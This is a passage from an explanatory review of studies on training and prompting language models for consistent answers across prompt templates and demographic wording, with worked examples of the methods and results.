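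Results on the hardest version of the questions, fill-in-the-blank, also show that GLM4-9B became more accurate and more consistent. Before training, it solved 24.8% of the questions in this version, and it solved about half of those in every other version too. After full training, it solved 32.5% in this version, and 60% of those in every other version.

The gain barely carried over to other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that was not in the training data, full training raised accuracy by 0.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 1.2 on open questions and 0.1 on true-or-false questions. Extra multiple-choice training did better on two of the three question types. Liu and colleagues didn't test the model on a type of question that was absent from its training.

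### Training across prompt templates

A template is a reusable prompt with a slot for each new case, and templates can differ in wording and layout. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several ways of training on many templates at once. They trained four base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets whose tasks and templates did not appear in training.

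The simplest method uses ordinary training but puts only one template in each batch, the group of examples behind a single update. PPCL, a more elaborate method, adds a penalty for inconsistency:

loss = prediction loss + λ × JS(answers with template 1, answers with template 2)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. A third method, CoIN, makes the model's internal representations of the same case in different templates more similar, and those of different cases less similar.

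Using one template per batch usually worked at least as well as the elaborate methods. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the average score with the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, where 1 is an exact match with the reference answer. But under every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of the model's average performance.

PPCL and CoIN both achieved their immediate aims. On new examples of the training tasks, PPCL made the Llama models' output probabilities more consistent than any other method did, but on unseen tasks it made Llama-3.2-1B less consistent than the other multi-template methods did. CoIN clearly separated different cases when the right answer was attached to the prompt, but hardly separated them when given the prompt alone, which is all a model has when it must answer. A developer who checked only the training tasks could easily conclude that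 either method had worked.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, looked for the problem in the training updates. Each template of an example produces a gradient, which says how much to raise or lower each parameter. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of parameters. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, handles the conflict as follows:

1. Set the smallest fifth of each template's values to zero.
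2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values to find which direction has more total weight.
3. Average only the values that point in that direction.

If three templates give a parameter the values +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5, the ordinary average is +0.1. Their total is positive, so Prompt-TIES drops the negative value and averages the other two, which gives +0.4.

On unseen tasks, this method nearly halved the variation in the two small models' answers to the same question, but it somewhat reduced accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained those models with LoRA, whose added parameters may not combine well in this way, so size may not be the reason.

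### Training for the same advice whoever asks

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race (black or white) or gender (female or male). A model is counterfactually invariant if changing such an irrelevant detail does not change the substance or tone of its answer.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on prompts that mention no people, then trained it using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Ordinary training of this kind made the model more helpful but also widened the differences in how it treated the groups. The reward model was partly responsible, because it scored an identical response higher under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%. It also tended to prefer responses written for the group named in the prompt,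 which rewards a model for tailoring its advice to that group.

Demir and colleagues tested four changes to the training:

| Objective | What it does |
|---|---|
| Response matching | Penalises differences in next-token probabilities between the two prompts |
| Reward symmetrisation | Averages a response's scores under both prompts, after swapping words such as "she" and "he" |
| Reward expectation matching | Penalises a difference between the two prompts' average scores |
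| Transformed matching | Makes the same comparison, but scores both sets of responses under one prompt at a time |

The last objective is needed because reward models have no common scale across prompts. A score of 7 under one prompt may be no better than a 6 under another. With x and x′ as the two prompts, y and y′ as responses to them, r as the reward and τ as the word swap, it minimises:

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

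If responses written for women average 7 under the female prompt, and responses written for men average 6 when swapped into it, the first half of the penalty is ½ × 1², or 0.5. If the reward model added 2 points to every response under that prompt, both averages would rise equally and this half would stay at 0.5.

All four objectives slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. Three model judges rated whether responses to unseen prompts kept the same substance, tone and assumptions about ability, and transformed matching scored best. Their agreement was only fair after correcting for chance, so small differences in the ratings mean little.

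With response matching, a model can satisfy a consistency measure without behaving consistently. The model did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, but its advice on saving money differed noticeably depending on whether the user mentioned being black or white. It recommended black-led churches and financial institutions to the black user. The next-token probabilities under the two prompts were almost the same at each step, but small differences accumulated over a long answer.

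The starting model treated the groups much more alike, so reinforcement learning increased the bias. The pretraining text could still be a source of the bias, because the starting model was also unhelpful and may have written too little useful advice for differences to show. The tests covered only the race and gender pairs used in training, so they don't show whether the gains extend to other groups.

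### Combining answers from several formats

Developers who can't retrain a model can ask the same question in several formats and combine the answers. A template ensemble averages the probability of each answer over N formats and picks the highest:

answer = the y with the largest (1/N) Σ P(y | question, format)

This method needs N runs of the model for each question. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared it with other remedies on 52 tasks and eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters, using ten formats and two solved examples in the prompt.

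| Method | Models with significantly lower spread | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher |
| Template ensemble | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Batch calibration seemed to give the most benefit for the resources it used, but only when the classes were balanced. When one class made up 90% of the cases, it ranked below an ordinary few-shot prompt. Fine-tuning improved accuracy but did not make most models less sensitive to format, and its benefit depended on the training data. Models fine-tuned on an outside dataset did worse than models given the plain few-shot prompt. Adding a consistency penalty like PPCL's gave lower accuracy and higher spread than fine-tuning on varied formats alone.

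Ensembles lost accuracy because one bad format can pull the average down too far. Suppose four formats give the right answer a probability of 60% and a fifth gives it 2%. The average is 48.4%, so with two possible answers the ensemble picks the wrong one. A majority vote picks the right answer by four votes to one, because each format counts as one vote however extreme its probability is.

Voting also works for models whose probabilities aren't available. On ten tasks, it cut the average spread from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1. Their spreads before voting were much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B's 16.1 points, though they were 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

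Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points in each model, as one would expect if voting across formats stabilises right and wrong answers alike. If five formats answer a question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

### What still helps stronger models

Voting is the only one of these remedies that has worked in a trial on large commercial models, and the models tested, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, are well behind those available in late 2026. Multi-format training still helped a 32-billion-parameter GLM4, raising the share of questions solved in all four versions from 26.0% to 31.1%. But that model was more robust before this training than the 9-billion-parameter version was after it.

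In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues found that higher average performance went with lower variance across 132,000 prompt variants. As with the arithmetic gap, some of this relationship is automatic, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary. Trials on stronger models therefore need harder tasks, but few of these trials use them.

### Accuracy where the association misleads

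An ensemble of templates can cancel the effects of features that differ between them, but not the effect of a word they all contain, such as the surname in questions about Anna Petrov.

Training for consistency can also make a model consistently wrong. Sadrieh inspected six questions on which ordinary multi-template training had produced very unstable answers. The model trained with Prompt-TIES answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

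Sadrieh recognised that a model that always fails would look perfectly stable, so the main measure of variation excludes questions that a model gets wrong under every template. This exclusion can distort comparisons between two models because it may remove different questions for each. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly under half of the templates, giving a variance of 0.25 on each. After training, it always gets one right and the other wrong. The measure then excludes the second question and falls to zero, although accuracy is still 50%. Some of the improvement from Prompt-TIES could be due to this effect, so a fair comparison would use the same questions for both models.

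Liu and colleagues and Seleznyov and colleagues report both consistency and accuracy over whole sets of questions, without separating out cases where a known association points to the wrong answer. Demir and colleagues come closest to separating these cases. Besides comparing responses across groups, they used a benchmark with 698 questions where the groups should be treated equally and 1,121 where a real difference, such as a legal one, should change the answer.

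For this test they trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the new objectives only where race or gender was irrelevant. Ordinary reinforcement learning lost accuracy on the equal-treatment questions, while transformed matching kept the accuracy it had early in training. But transformed matching scored below ordinary reinforcement learning on the questions where the difference between groups mattered. In open-ended answers it used relevant demographic information about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning did, so the loss may be limited to multiple-choice questions. On a separate test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, the final gap between groups was as large as under ordinary reinforcement learning.
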